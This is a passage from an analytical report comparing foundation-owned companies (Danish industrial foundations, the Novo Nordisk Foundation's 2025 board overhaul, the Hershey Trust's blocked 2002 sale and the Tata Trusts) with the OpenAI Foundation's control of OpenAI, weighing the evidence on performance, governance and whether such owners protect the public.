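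That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 20 companies are too few to reveal a moderate difference. In the working paper behind the article, Thomsen and Rose (2002) estimated that foundation-owned companies earned one percentage point more on their assets than other companies, after adjusting for industry, size and debt. The reported significance level implies a margin of error from about 2 points worse to 4 points better, which is wide given that the average company earned only 4.9 percent. Much worse performance is therefore unlikely, but a modest shortfall is still possible.

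Later work covers more companies. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a report by the Thai business school Sasin on a talk by Thomsen, describes a sample of 318 listed firms followed from 2000 to 2020. Thomsen found that foundation-controlled companies were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. Hansmann and Thomsen also cite German and Swedish studies that found no general weakness, but they report a 2014 finding that smaller foundation-owned companies tend to underperform, while larger ones do better than their peers.

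### Less debt, longer lives and fewer dismissals

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 study by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, used Danish data to compare foundations with other kinds of owner. Foundations kept their companies longer, and those companies had less debt, replaced managers less often and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

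A permanent owner with one large asset should behave this cautiously if it wants to avoid ruin. But OpenAI's cash burn and computing commitments suggest that foundation control has not made the company financially cautious.

In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample of Danish companies owned by foundations, about 6.5 percent changed their chief executive each year, compared with 17 percent in a study of American companies. The low turnover could reflect either patience or weak oversight. A foundation that wants to enforce safety must be willing to replace managers who resist, which Danish foundations rarely do.

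Thomsen has written or co-written most of the Danish research, and industrial foundations have paid for some of it. In a *Corrigendum* (2019) to the long-term ownership study, he and his co-authors added that nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund it. This is a good reason to want more independent studies, although the German and Swedish results make it less likely that the main finding is due to the funding.

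### Managerial distance

Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen also asked why some foundation-owned companies do much better than others. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they proposed that the answer is "managerial distance," roughly how far a foundation's board stands back from running the company and sees its results as an outside owner would. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no staff or office of its own. At the other, the foundation has a separate board and its own premises, shares ownership of the company with outside investors, and also controls other companies.

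They later renamed the measure the Foundation Governance Index and published the work in a law journal in 2021. The 2018 draft covers 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, each with a foundation holding more than half of the votes. A company scores one point for each feature in the table. The maximum is five because a company's outside shares can't be both listed and privately held. Return on assets is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of the company's assets.

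| Feature | Share of sample | Return on assets with it | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two foundation directors sit on the company's board | 41% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Private investors own some of the shares | 29% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Some shares trade on the stock exchange | 13% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| The foundation owns more than one company | 27% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| The foundation has a separate address | 24% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
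| The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose | 73% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Companies that scored zero or one earned about 3 percent on their assets, while those that scored five earned 12.6 percent. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5 percent.

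They suggest that managers find it harder to win over a board they don't sit on, and that separate directors are less prone to groupthink. The data on chief executives fit this account. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a new chief executive by about 1.6, and the link seemed strongest when profits were low.

Complete separation did not work well either. Companies earned 9.4 percent when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, but only 3.5 percent when none did and 4 percent when all did. The overlap at OpenAI is 82 percent. One or two shared directors may be enough to keep a foundation informed.

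Separating the boards would not necessarily raise a company's profits by this much. The relationship disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time. The index hardly changed within companies, so that test could not have detected much, but its result leaves open the possibility that success came first. A profitable company can more easily list its shares, and its foundation can afford to buy other businesses.

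The paper's best evidence that distance between foundation and company raises profits, rather than the reverse, is that a company's index score in 1998 predicted its profits in 2003–2008, whereas high profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later. The paper acknowledges that a single year of profits is an unreliable guide. Companies whose foundation had its own chief executive also earned 2.8 points less, which seems to count against the theory because a separate executive ought to increase the distance.

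Distance between a foundation and its company could help or hurt a safety mission. OpenAI's managers would find it harder to win over foundation directors who are more separate from the company. But Hansmann and Thomsen designed the distance index to capture how strongly a board focuses on profit. If their theory is right, separation makes a foundation a more demanding investor without necessarily making it better at protecting the public.

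The last row of the table, on charitable purpose, is the most relevant to the OpenAI Foundation's conflict. Hansmann and Thomsen expected foundations that give to charity to push harder for profits, because profits pay for the gifts. Companies owned by foundations with a general charitable purpose earned somewhat more, but the difference was no longer significant once Hansmann and Thomsen adjusted for other factors. Their measure is also crude, since it groups a foundation devoted solely to medical research with those that have no charitable purpose. It is therefore plausible but unproven that needing grant money makes a foundation more eager for profit.

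### Why do they keep up with other companies?

Hansmann and Thomsen reject several simple explanations. The companies pay the same taxes as others, sell much of their output in competitive foreign markets, and have too little debt for lenders to supervise them closely. Ambition is also an unlikely motive for the foundations' directors, whose average age is 64.

A long horizon is a more promising explanation. Without the threat of a takeover, a company can invest in research that takes many years to pay off. But freedom from the stock market can't be the whole explanation, because listed companies had the highest returns in the sample. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors who can't be dismissed can learn from the share price without panicking when it falls.

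Companies owned by foundations put more weight on reputation and identity than other companies do. Foundation directors often describe their job as carrying out the founder's wishes, and they may take pride in the company as if they had inherited it. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish company, puts the business first and gives only surplus profits to good causes. The OpenAI Foundation's mission comes before the company's success, so its directors should not feel the same duty to make the company prosper. Danish foundations rarely face a conflict between their mission and the company's success, so they are an imperfect guide to how the OpenAI Foundation will resolve one.

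Dependence on the company's income may also encourage discipline, because a foundation that relies on one company's dividends has a strong interest in that company's survival. Thomsen and Rose cite theoretical work in which firms that aim to survive build up reserves and eventually outnumber those that simply maximize profit. They add that a foundation could invest in other shares and bonds, so it has reason to expect a market return from its own company. The OpenAI Foundation receives no dividends and can't easily sell its shares, so neither argument applies well to it yet.

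### Do the comparisons flatter foundations?

Founders seldom set up a foundation to own a failing business, so these companies probably started out stronger than average. Hansmann and Thomsen respond that foundations had owned the companies in their sample for about four decades on average, long enough for an early advantage to fade. That is reasonable, but their sample excludes companies that failed or were sold during those decades. Thomsen and Rose also excluded every company that left the stock exchange during the four years they studied.

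Takeovers also distort the comparison. Foreign buyers often acquire profitable Danish companies and take them off the exchange, while foundations generally refuse to sell, so the comparison group loses some of its best companies. This refusal may also partly explain why foundation-owned companies survive longer, since they are less likely to disappear in a merger.

A high rate of return can even be a sign that a company is short of capital. Such a company will fund only its best projects and pass up others that would still have been worthwhile, which raises its average return but lowers its total profit. Given these biases, the evidence supports the claim that foundation-owned companies roughly keep up with others, but not that foundation ownership makes them more profitable.

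### Would they give up profit to protect outsiders?

A company that skips an expensive safety test will look more profitable, and if the resulting harm falls on other people, its accounts may never show it. Profit and survival therefore don't measure whether an owner protects outsiders. A better test would compare how quickly foundation-owned drugmakers and their rivals withdraw a medicine suspected of causing harm, or how much each spends on preventing pollution beyond what the law requires.

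Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned companies use more labor than similar companies. That could mean they sacrifice some profit to preserve jobs, but it could also reflect employees' own power within the company. German law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 500 workers, and half if it has more than 2,000. A 2005 study by Thomsen, listed in his lecture slides, found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, but a company can earn a good reputation without making costly sacrifices.

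According to Hansmann's theory of nonprofits, customers who can't judge the quality of what they are buying may trust a nonprofit because its managers gain little by cheating them. Customers can't easily judge the safety of an AI model, so this reason for trust could apply to OpenAI. But the theory covers people who deal with the company and can take their business elsewhere, not bystanders. It also assumes that the people in charge don't profit personally, and many of OpenAI's employees own shares.

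Foundation ownership did not stop some Danish banks from taking excessive risks and failing in the 2008 financial crisis. Hansmann and Thomsen left Denmark's foundation-owned banks out of their sample, mainly for accounting reasons. A 1988 law allowed savings associations to become listed banks under foundation control, but only six of the 17 that converted still existed in 2009. Critics partly blamed the failures on poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Until 2011, Denmark required more than half of those directors to sit on the bank's own board. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

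## How did the Novo Nordisk Foundation act when its company's value fell?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened quickly to restore the company's growth. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, lost about half of its market value in the year to May 2025. The foundation is a charity with voting control of the company, which is its main asset. After the fall in value, it pressed for a new chief executive. In November it replaced most of the company's board and made its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, the company's chair as well. Danish foundations seldom use their power this openly.

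### A quarter of the shares, three-quarters of the votes

The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that manages its wealth. Novo Holdings says in a fact sheet that it has 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3 percent of the votes. It also controls Novonesis, a maker of enzymes and microorganisms for industry, with 25.5 percent of the shares and 63.4 percent of the votes.

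The gap between shares and votes comes from Novo Nordisk's two classes of stock. An A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value. Investors trade the B shares on the stock exchange. According to Novo Nordisk's governance page, Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which make up 24 percent of the capital and carry 76 percent of the votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require its directors to block any sale of those A shares and to keep enough money in reserve to buy new shares when the companies raise capital. The foundation may give up control only in a transaction such as a merger or a capital increase, and only if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board and the Danish foundation authority must agree.

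The first purpose in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter is "to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of the two companies, ahead of medical research and other good causes. The foundation therefore had a reason to rescue its company that the OpenAI Foundation would lack, because the OpenAI Foundation has no such duty to support a business for its own sake.

### How much of the money came from one company?

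The Danish foundation depends less on a single company than the OpenAI Foundation does, because Novo Holdings has been building a portfolio of other investments since 2000. The table is in billions of Danish kroner (about 6.5 to the dollar) and uses figures from the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* and Novo Holdings' annual results (2026). The 2024 value of the shares is the total minus the other investments.

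| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, at year-end | 831 | 456 |
| Other investments, at year-end | 229 | 238 |
| Total | 1,060 | 694 |
| Dividends from the two companies | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Gain from selling Novo Nordisk shares | 10.1 | 0 |
| Return on other investments | 36.9 | 5.8 |
| Dividend from Novo Holdings to the foundation | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Grants awarded, net | 8.1 | 10.8 |

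The two companies' shares shrank from 78 to 66 percent of the total, mainly because they lost 45 percent of their value. Their dividends supplied nearly three-quarters of Novo Holdings' income and returns in 2025, compared with about half over the past ten years, when other investments supplied the rest.

The lost value, about 375 billion kroner, equaled more than 30 years of grants at the 2025 rate. Yet the foundation awarded a record amount in grants that year, a third more than in 2024. Dividends come out of profits, and Novo Nordisk's net profit rose slightly in 2025 while its share price collapsed. Novo Holdings also passed on only 6 billion kroner to the foundation and kept the rest. Because many grants run for several years, the foundation had to pay out only 7.7 billion kroner in cash in 2025.

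A shortage of grant money therefore did not force the foundation to intervene. It expected to award more in 2026, about 11.9 billion kroner, although Novo Nordisk forecast lower sales. The OpenAI Foundation would find a similar collapse harder to withstand, because it receives no dividends and has no comparable portfolio.

### The chief executive and the job cuts

Pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk's dropping share price spells the end for CEO* reports that demand for Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic once made Novo Nordisk the largest listed company in Europe. Its shares fell 50 percent between mid-2024 and May 2025. The Express Tribune's *Novo Nordisk CEO steps down amid obesity drug market setbacks* (2025) mentions stronger competition and disappointing trials of the company's next drug.

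On 16 May 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Sales, profits and the share price had almost tripled during his eight years in charge. In the announcement, the company said the foundation's board had started the discussion about replacing him sooner, citing market difficulties and the falling share price as background. According to the foundation's annual report, its board played a smaller role, and the company's directors made the decision after a dialogue, with the foundation's support. The company's account is more revealing, because directors can hardly ignore such a request from an owner with 77 percent of the votes.

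Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, joined its board as an observer. He linked this move to the share price too, saying the foundation wanted to be "closer to the discussions in the company's board," according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*.

Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August and on 10 September announced a restructuring plan that included 9,000 job cuts. The company had about 69,500 employees at the end of the year. The foundation said it fully supported the plan, although some of the German research suggests that foundation owners may protect jobs in ordinary times. By then the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly.

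### The break with the independent directors

The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should oversee the recovery. The board offered to add some directors with new skills while keeping enough existing ones for continuity. The foundation wanted a much larger change, according to its statement of 21 October (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). Sørensen said Doustdar needed a board with new skills and perspectives, and that the market was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March.

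That day, seven of the 12 board members announced that they would leave. They were chair Helge Lund, his deputy and five independent directors. The five who stayed were four employee representatives and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings.

Fortune (2025) described the dispute as one over the pace of change, and Sørensen later criticized the old board for reacting too slowly to problems in the American market. Lund, however, told shareholders in November that the two sides had been unable to agree on "governance principles" or the board's future membership, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Both accounts are plausible, since the foundation could have wanted faster change while the directors objected to how it was taking charge. The stated disagreement was about speed and control, not patients' safety or drug prices.

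Shareholders voted on 14 November, 24 days after the break became public. The foundation had enough votes to win even if every other investor opposed it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The fund's 1.79 percent stake carried only about 0.6 percent of the votes. Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the California teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes.

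### The foundation suspends its own rules

Critics objected most to Sørensen holding two chairmanships, which was unprecedented in Novo Nordisk's history and broke the foundation's own principles for its group of companies. Under those principles, Novo Nordisk should have an independent chair. A director may sit on two boards only if they are adjacent in the chain from the foundation to Novo Holdings to the operating company, so a foundation director should not sit on Novo Nordisk's board at all.

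The Novo Nordisk Foundation answered the criticism in a one-page notice, *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*. The foundation's board had decided that the need for a leader with long experience of the group "currently outweighs the need to ensure arm's length relationship." Sørensen would serve for two to three years, help the new managers restore growth, and find a permanent successor. He also stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings.

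This is a reasonable defense of a short emergency appointment, but it confirms the critics' main point that the board that had adopted the principles could set them aside when they became inconvenient. The limit of two to three years is intended but not binding. The Danish Business Authority supervises the foundation's compliance with the law and its charter, and the charter doesn't require Novo Nordisk to have an independent chair.

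The Norwegian fund abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Nordisk-Chairman*). Independent directors protect small investors from an owner who runs the company for its own benefit. That danger was limited here, since a higher share price would help both the foundation and the other shareholders. The more practical worry is that nobody on the board is well placed to tell Sørensen he is wrong. Hansmann and Thomsen's finding in favor of a few shared directors only partly addresses this, because their index doesn't distinguish between a chair and an ordinary member, who has much less influence.

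Even when suspended, the Danish rules look strict compared with OpenAI's. At Novo Nordisk, one person needed a formal exception to sit on both boards, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors routinely do so. However, the OpenAI Foundation made its governance promises to two attorneys general, so it can't simply exempt itself from them.

### Did the intervention work?

The share price kept falling after the new board took over. BioSpace reported that in February 2026 Novo Nordisk's market value fell to its lowest since before American regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021. That month the company nominated two experienced drug executives to the board. insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας* called the nominations a test of Sørensen's promise to strengthen the board's knowledge of the industry. Shareholders re-elected Sørensen in March.

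Novo Nordisk's sales then did better than it had expected. At the start of 2026, the company expected sales and operating profit to fall by 4 to 12 percent. By November, it expected anything from a 2 percent fall to a 2 percent rise after adjusting for currencies, according to trend's *Wegovy-Nachfrage treibt Novo Nordisk Gewinn an* (2026). The main reason was a pill version of Wegovy, which brought in about 5.4 billion kroner in the third quarter.

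The company had still not fully recovered. *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that third-quarter net profit was 16 percent lower than a year earlier. The shares stood at about 270 kroner just before the results, which values the whole company at roughly $186 billion at the March 2026 exchange rate. The Norwegian fund's holding implies a value of about $310 billion at the end of June 2025, so the company had lost about another 40 percent of its value since then.

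According to Calatayud in *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo*, investors also worried about the next generation of drugs after weak trial data for CagriSema, a treatment for obesity and diabetes. Leadership changes continued, with the finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, due to leave by the end of December 2026 after 27 years at the company.

The new directors can take only limited credit for the better sales. The pill went on sale in January 2026, about two months after the vote, so the old board must have overseen most of the work on it. It had also appointed Doustdar. His restructuring may well have helped, but there is no way to know whether he would have done worse with Lund as chair.

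### Would the foundation restrain the company at its own expense?

None of the foundation's known demands in 2025 required Novo Nordisk to give up profit for the public's benefit. A foundation would be requiring that if it made its company sell insulin for less than the managers wanted, or withdraw a profitable drug before regulators insisted. A case like that from the foundation's earlier decades would be more useful for understanding the OpenAI Foundation's conflict than the boardroom dispute is.

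Two of the foundation's sacrifices come close but don't qualify. Novo Nordisk suspended its share buyback in 2025, which deprived Novo Holdings of a source of cash that had produced a gain of 10.1 billion kroner the year before. But the money stayed in a company the foundation controls, and the foundation expected the buyback to resume in 2026. The ban on selling A shares has probably cost the foundation far more, because it could not sell most of its stake when the price was near its peak. But the ban restrains the foundation, not the company, in order to protect the company's independence.

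The foundation's stated aims also give it little reason to hold Novo Nordisk back. Its corporate mission is to be an engaged owner of the two companies, earn attractive returns and make strategic investments. Health is part of its philanthropic mission, which it pursues through grants. A medicine company that prospers will often also improve health, so the two missions seldom conflict in the way that speed and safety can at an AI developer.

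The foundation acted over a falling share price even though its grants were secure and it had about $37 billion in other investments. This suggests that diversifying an endowment would not by itself make a charity indifferent to its company's value. It is weak evidence about OpenAI, however, because the Danish foundation's charter requires it to look after the business.

The speed of the intervention is more encouraging for anyone who hopes the OpenAI Foundation would act on safety. It shows that a charity with less than a third of the shares can replace most of a large company's board within a month. But the Danish foundation could remove the company's directors because they were different people from its own. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves, because they also sit on the company's board.

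The Danish foundation could also see clearly that something was wrong, because the stock exchange published the company's share price every trading day. No market price measures how dangerous an AI model is. The OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to rely on what the company's staff and the Safety and Security Committee told them, and might not learn of a danger until after a release they should have stopped.

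## Why did the Hershey Trust try to sell its company, and who stopped it?

The Hershey Trust tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company in 2002 because more than half of the trust's endowment was in the company's shares. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect jobs in the company's home town. The trustees gave up eight weeks after their plan became public. A charity may therefore be unable to reduce its dependence on a company even when its board wants to, because other people rely on the charity's control.

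### The school and its shares

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in Hershey, Pennsylvania, in 1909. In 1918 he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including $60 million of stock in his chocolate company. The school now admits girls too, and in 2002 it had about 1,300 children from poor families. A separate firm, the Hershey Trust Company, is the trustee. Its board supplies the school's managers, who direct the trust's investments, so one small group runs the charity and controls the chocolate company.

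That control depends on two classes of stock. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for each common share, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at The Hershey Company*. Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods* reported that the trust had 31 percent of the stock and 77 percent of the votes in 2002. The proportions are similar today. The Hershey Company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 148.1 million common shares and 54.6 million Class B shares, nearly all of the latter under the trust company's control. Class B therefore accounts for 27 percent of the stock and 79 percent of the votes.

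The trust receives a lower dividend in exchange for those extra votes. The Hershey Company's *Hershey Declares Quarterly Dividends* (2026) lists a quarterly dividend of $1.452 per common share and $1.320 per Class B share. Over a year, the difference comes to about $29 million on the Class B stock.

Hershey shares made up 57 percent of the trust's $5.8 billion at the end of July 2002, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). News of the planned sale had pushed up the share price six days earlier, and at the old price the proportion would have been about 52 percent. The company's dividends supplied 40 percent of the trust's investment income. Federal limits on charities' business holdings did not force the trust to sell, because its class of charity is exempt.

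The school's dependence on dividends had made the company cautious long before 2002. When Milton Hershey's gift became public in 1923, managers began to resist new production and marketing methods, fearing that a mistake would endanger the school's income. After the Second World War, his successor rationed the company's products instead of expanding to meet demand, and built silos to store a huge reserve of cocoa beans. The company fell behind its rival Mars in the 1970s, and although it later regained the lead in North America, it never built a comparable business abroad.

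The Hershey Trust's financial needs held the company back, but the managers were protecting a steady income rather than the public. The OpenAI Foundation has no dividends to protect, so it has less reason to want steady profits.

### Why the trustees wanted to sell

The trust was taking a risk that did not raise its expected return. Suppose ten companies in unrelated industries offer the same expected return and the same risk, measured by the variance of the return. An investor who splits her money equally among them has the same expected return as if she had bought only one, but a tenth of the variance. The trust's investment adviser later testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or independent school.

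The collapse of Enron and WorldCom had made the trustees more aware of this danger. At meetings in December 2001, the attorney general's office had also reportedly urged them to diversify. In its announcement, the trust cited its "fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust" (Education Week, 2002).

The document that created the trust gave the trustees "full power and authority" over its investments and did not require them to keep the company. They could have sold some shares back to the company and kept control, but they rejected that option and asked for bids for the whole business.

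### Eight weeks in 2002

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 25 July. The company's chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees that he disagreed with the plan and had offered the trust other ways to diversify. Residents feared for their jobs and put up signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town." The school's alumni association, which had earlier accused the trustees of conflicts of interest, asked Attorney General Mike Fisher to remove them. Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor in that November's election, opposed the sale, as did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell.

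On 6 August, Fisher asked the trustees to find another way to diversify, but the next day they decided to continue with the sale. He then turned to the Orphans' Court, the local court with authority over the trust. His main witness at a hearing on 3 September was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient factories, probably starting with the nearly 100-year-old plant in Hershey. The trust's lawyer argued that Fisher had no authority to ask for an injunction and that a delay would drive bidders away, according to the Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale*.

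Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day. While the case continued, his order barred the trustees from any agreement that could commit them to selling "any or all" of the trust's Hershey shares. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania reproduced the order in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*.

Fisher's office argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the community. The trustees replied that a trust benefits the public by achieving its purpose, here educating needy children, and not through the jobs its investments happen to support. Fisher conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but saw no need to sell within weeks. Morgan noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's expenses.

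The trustees had the stronger argument, because the trust's founding document named only the school as its purpose. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* says a trustee could reasonably have voted either way on the sale, but it condemns the attorney general and the courts for overturning basic principles of trust law. Fisher's argument would be more persuasive against the OpenAI Foundation, because its beneficiaries really are the whole public. An attorney general who opposed the foundation's sale of its control of OpenAI could claim to be defending the charity's purpose.

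Bids for Hershey were due on 14 September. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered about $10.5 billion, or $10.2 billion according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

On 17 September the trustees met for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Just before midnight, they voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The appeals court upheld the injunction the next day, when its decision hardly mattered. Hershey's shares closed that day at $65, making the trust's roughly 43 million shares worth about $1 billion less than Wrigley had offered for them. However, Wrigley would have paid partly in its own stock, so the sale would not have fully diversified the trust.

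### The law that followed

In October, Morgan lifted the injunction but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. He also called the trustees "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve." A month later, Fisher announced that ten of the 17 would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale. The four new trustees all came from central Pennsylvania.

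On 6 November the governor signed a law that made another attempt much harder. It requires trustees of a charitable trust to consider how their investment decisions would affect a community that depends on a business the trust owns. Before selling control of a listed company that the founder gave to the trust, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in Pennsylvania.

If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They must show that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the trust's charitable purpose. The best time to diversify is while the company is healthy, but that is when trustees would find it hardest to prove either. By the time they could, the shares might already have lost much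 of their value.

California's agreement with the OpenAI Foundation is milder, because it requires notice of a change of control but does not make the Foundation prove that a sale is necessary. Its clause on moving a headquarters out of the state could still help an official under pressure to protect local jobs.

### What the share price showed

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the failed sale cost. Their method, an event study, compares a stock's return on the day of some news with the return that the rest of the market would have led investors to expect:

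Expected return = λ + φ × market return

Here φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares usually move with the market, and λ is their average daily return when the market doesn't move. Klick and Sitkoff estimated both from the 100 trading days before the news, using the S&P 500 index of large American companies as the market. The difference between the actual and expected return is the "abnormal" return, which they attribute to the news.

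They reasoned that good trustees would already have used their votes to make the managers run the company as profitably as possible. If so, news of a sale should have left the share price unchanged or lowered it.

| Date in 2002 | News | Share price, previous close to close | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The sale plan becomes public | $62.50 to $78.30 | +25.5% |
| 4 September | The court blocks the sale | $75.60 to $72.51 | −4.7% |
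| 5 September | The trustees appeal | $72.51 to $74.30 | +3.0% |
| 18 September | Investors learn that the trustees have given up | $73.81 to $65.00 | −11.8% |

The first jump was 21 times the stock's normal daily variation. The final fall was smaller, probably because investors had already begun to doubt that the sale would happen.

In a study of one company, a chance movement can look like an effect, so Klick and Sitkoff repeated the calculation for 600 randomly chosen days in other years. The July and 18 September results remained far outside the normal range, but the fall on the day of the injunction was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Shares in Cadbury, Tootsie Roll and the food company ConAgra also rose unusually on 25 July, and adjusting for their movements reduced Hershey's abnormal return that day to 22.6 percent. These checks leave little doubt that investors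 valued the company more highly when they expected the trust to sell it.

Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth, including about $850 million that belonged to the trust. Both figures seem about a quarter too high, because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5 percent by the company's market value after the jump, $10.7 billion, but the 25.5 percent was a rise from the earlier value of about $8.5 billion. Using the earlier value gives a loss of about $2.2 billion, of which the trust's share was just under $700 million.

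### Was it all a loss?

The price jump doesn't prove that the trustees had managed the company badly. Buyers often pay extra for control, sometimes because the two businesses will earn more together, or because the buyer's executives want to run a larger company. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trust lost the money whatever the buyer's reason for offering it. That is true for the trust, but for society as a whole, an excessive price only moves money from the buyer's shareholders to the seller's. For this reason, they decline to measure the loss by Wrigley's bid, but the same doubt applies to the July share price, since investors were largely guessing what a buyer would bid.

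Some of the shareholders' gain could also have come at workers' expense. If a buyer had raised profits by closing the Hershey plant, losses to employees and the town would have partly offset the gain in the share price. Klick and Sitkoff ask whether the benefit to the town was worth the trust's loss, which they estimate at $62,000 per company employee. The corrected figure is about $50,000.

Fisher claimed in campaign ads that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs. Even if he was right, shareholders gave up roughly $360,000 per job. The state could have protected displaced workers for much less, though money would not have replaced everything the town feared losing. A local official, August Memmi, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that residents took pride in the Hershey name and would lose part of their identity without the company.

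It is also unclear how much the school's pupils lost. The trust already had more income than the school spent, and the school served no more children at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Another $700 million might have stayed in the endowment. But the trustees could have used it to educate more children, and Morgan had ruled in 1999 that the Hersheys' main intention was to care for as many children as the income allowed.

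Judged by later share prices, whether the trustees should have sold depends on the date chosen. Wrigley's offer of $89 a share is equivalent to $44.50 after a two-for-one share split in 2004. In June 2025, Hershey's shares closed at about $167, less than four times that price, while the S&P 500 had risen about sevenfold since the vote. But in May 2023, when Hershey traded above $270, the trust had done better by keeping its shares than it would have in the index. These comparisons leave out dividends. The trustees had wanted to avoid the risk of swings as large as the one between these two dates.

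### The trust as an owner since 2002

The trust kept control of the company, but this did not guarantee the jobs that Fisher had fought for. In early 2007 the company announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico. Its chief executive resigned soon afterward, and the trust replaced several of the company's directors. The trust may have been reacting to weak results, as a demanding investor would, or to local anger about the cuts. Either way, the charity could still change the company's leadership even though it had been unable to sell the company.

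In June 2016, Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion takeover bid from Mondelez, the maker of Oreos, according to reports cited by the Michigan Business & Entrepreneurial Law Review. Mondelez gave up in August. The board formally made the decision, but no bidder can take over Hershey without the trust's votes. The Pennsylvania law also gave the trustees a reason to refuse, because they would have struggled to prove that a thriving company needed to be sold.

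The trust was in turmoil that summer and was working out governance reforms with the attorney general's office. Fortune (2016) suggested that a more stable board might be more willing to reconsider its ownership of Hershey. By then the company accounted for more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, a larger share than when the trustees had tried to sell it. Sitkoff told the magazine that the children's money was still exposed to "needless risk."

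The trust still controls the company, with 79 percent of the votes. The Hershey Trust Company's reported stock holdings, nearly all in Hershey, were worth about $11.8 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Blarkad's *Hershey Trust Co* (2026). Their value had risen by about $1.4 billion in three months and could just as easily fall by that much. A shareholder proposal asked the company to report votes separately for each class of stock from its 2026 annual meeting, so that investors could see whether the other shareholders agreed with the trust. The trust could defeat such a proposal alone.

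## What are the Tata Trusts' disputes over dividends, listing and control about?

The Tata Trusts are Indian charities that together own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's largest conglomerate. They are fighting over whether Tata Sons must list its shares on a stock exchange, as India's central bank has ordered. The trusts officially oppose a listing, but some of their own trustees support it, and in November 2026 two of the trusts sued the company. The central bank's order would open a charity-controlled company to outside investors, whereas at Hershey a public official stopped a charity from selling its company. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trusts pay for their grants with dividends.

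### Where the grant money comes from

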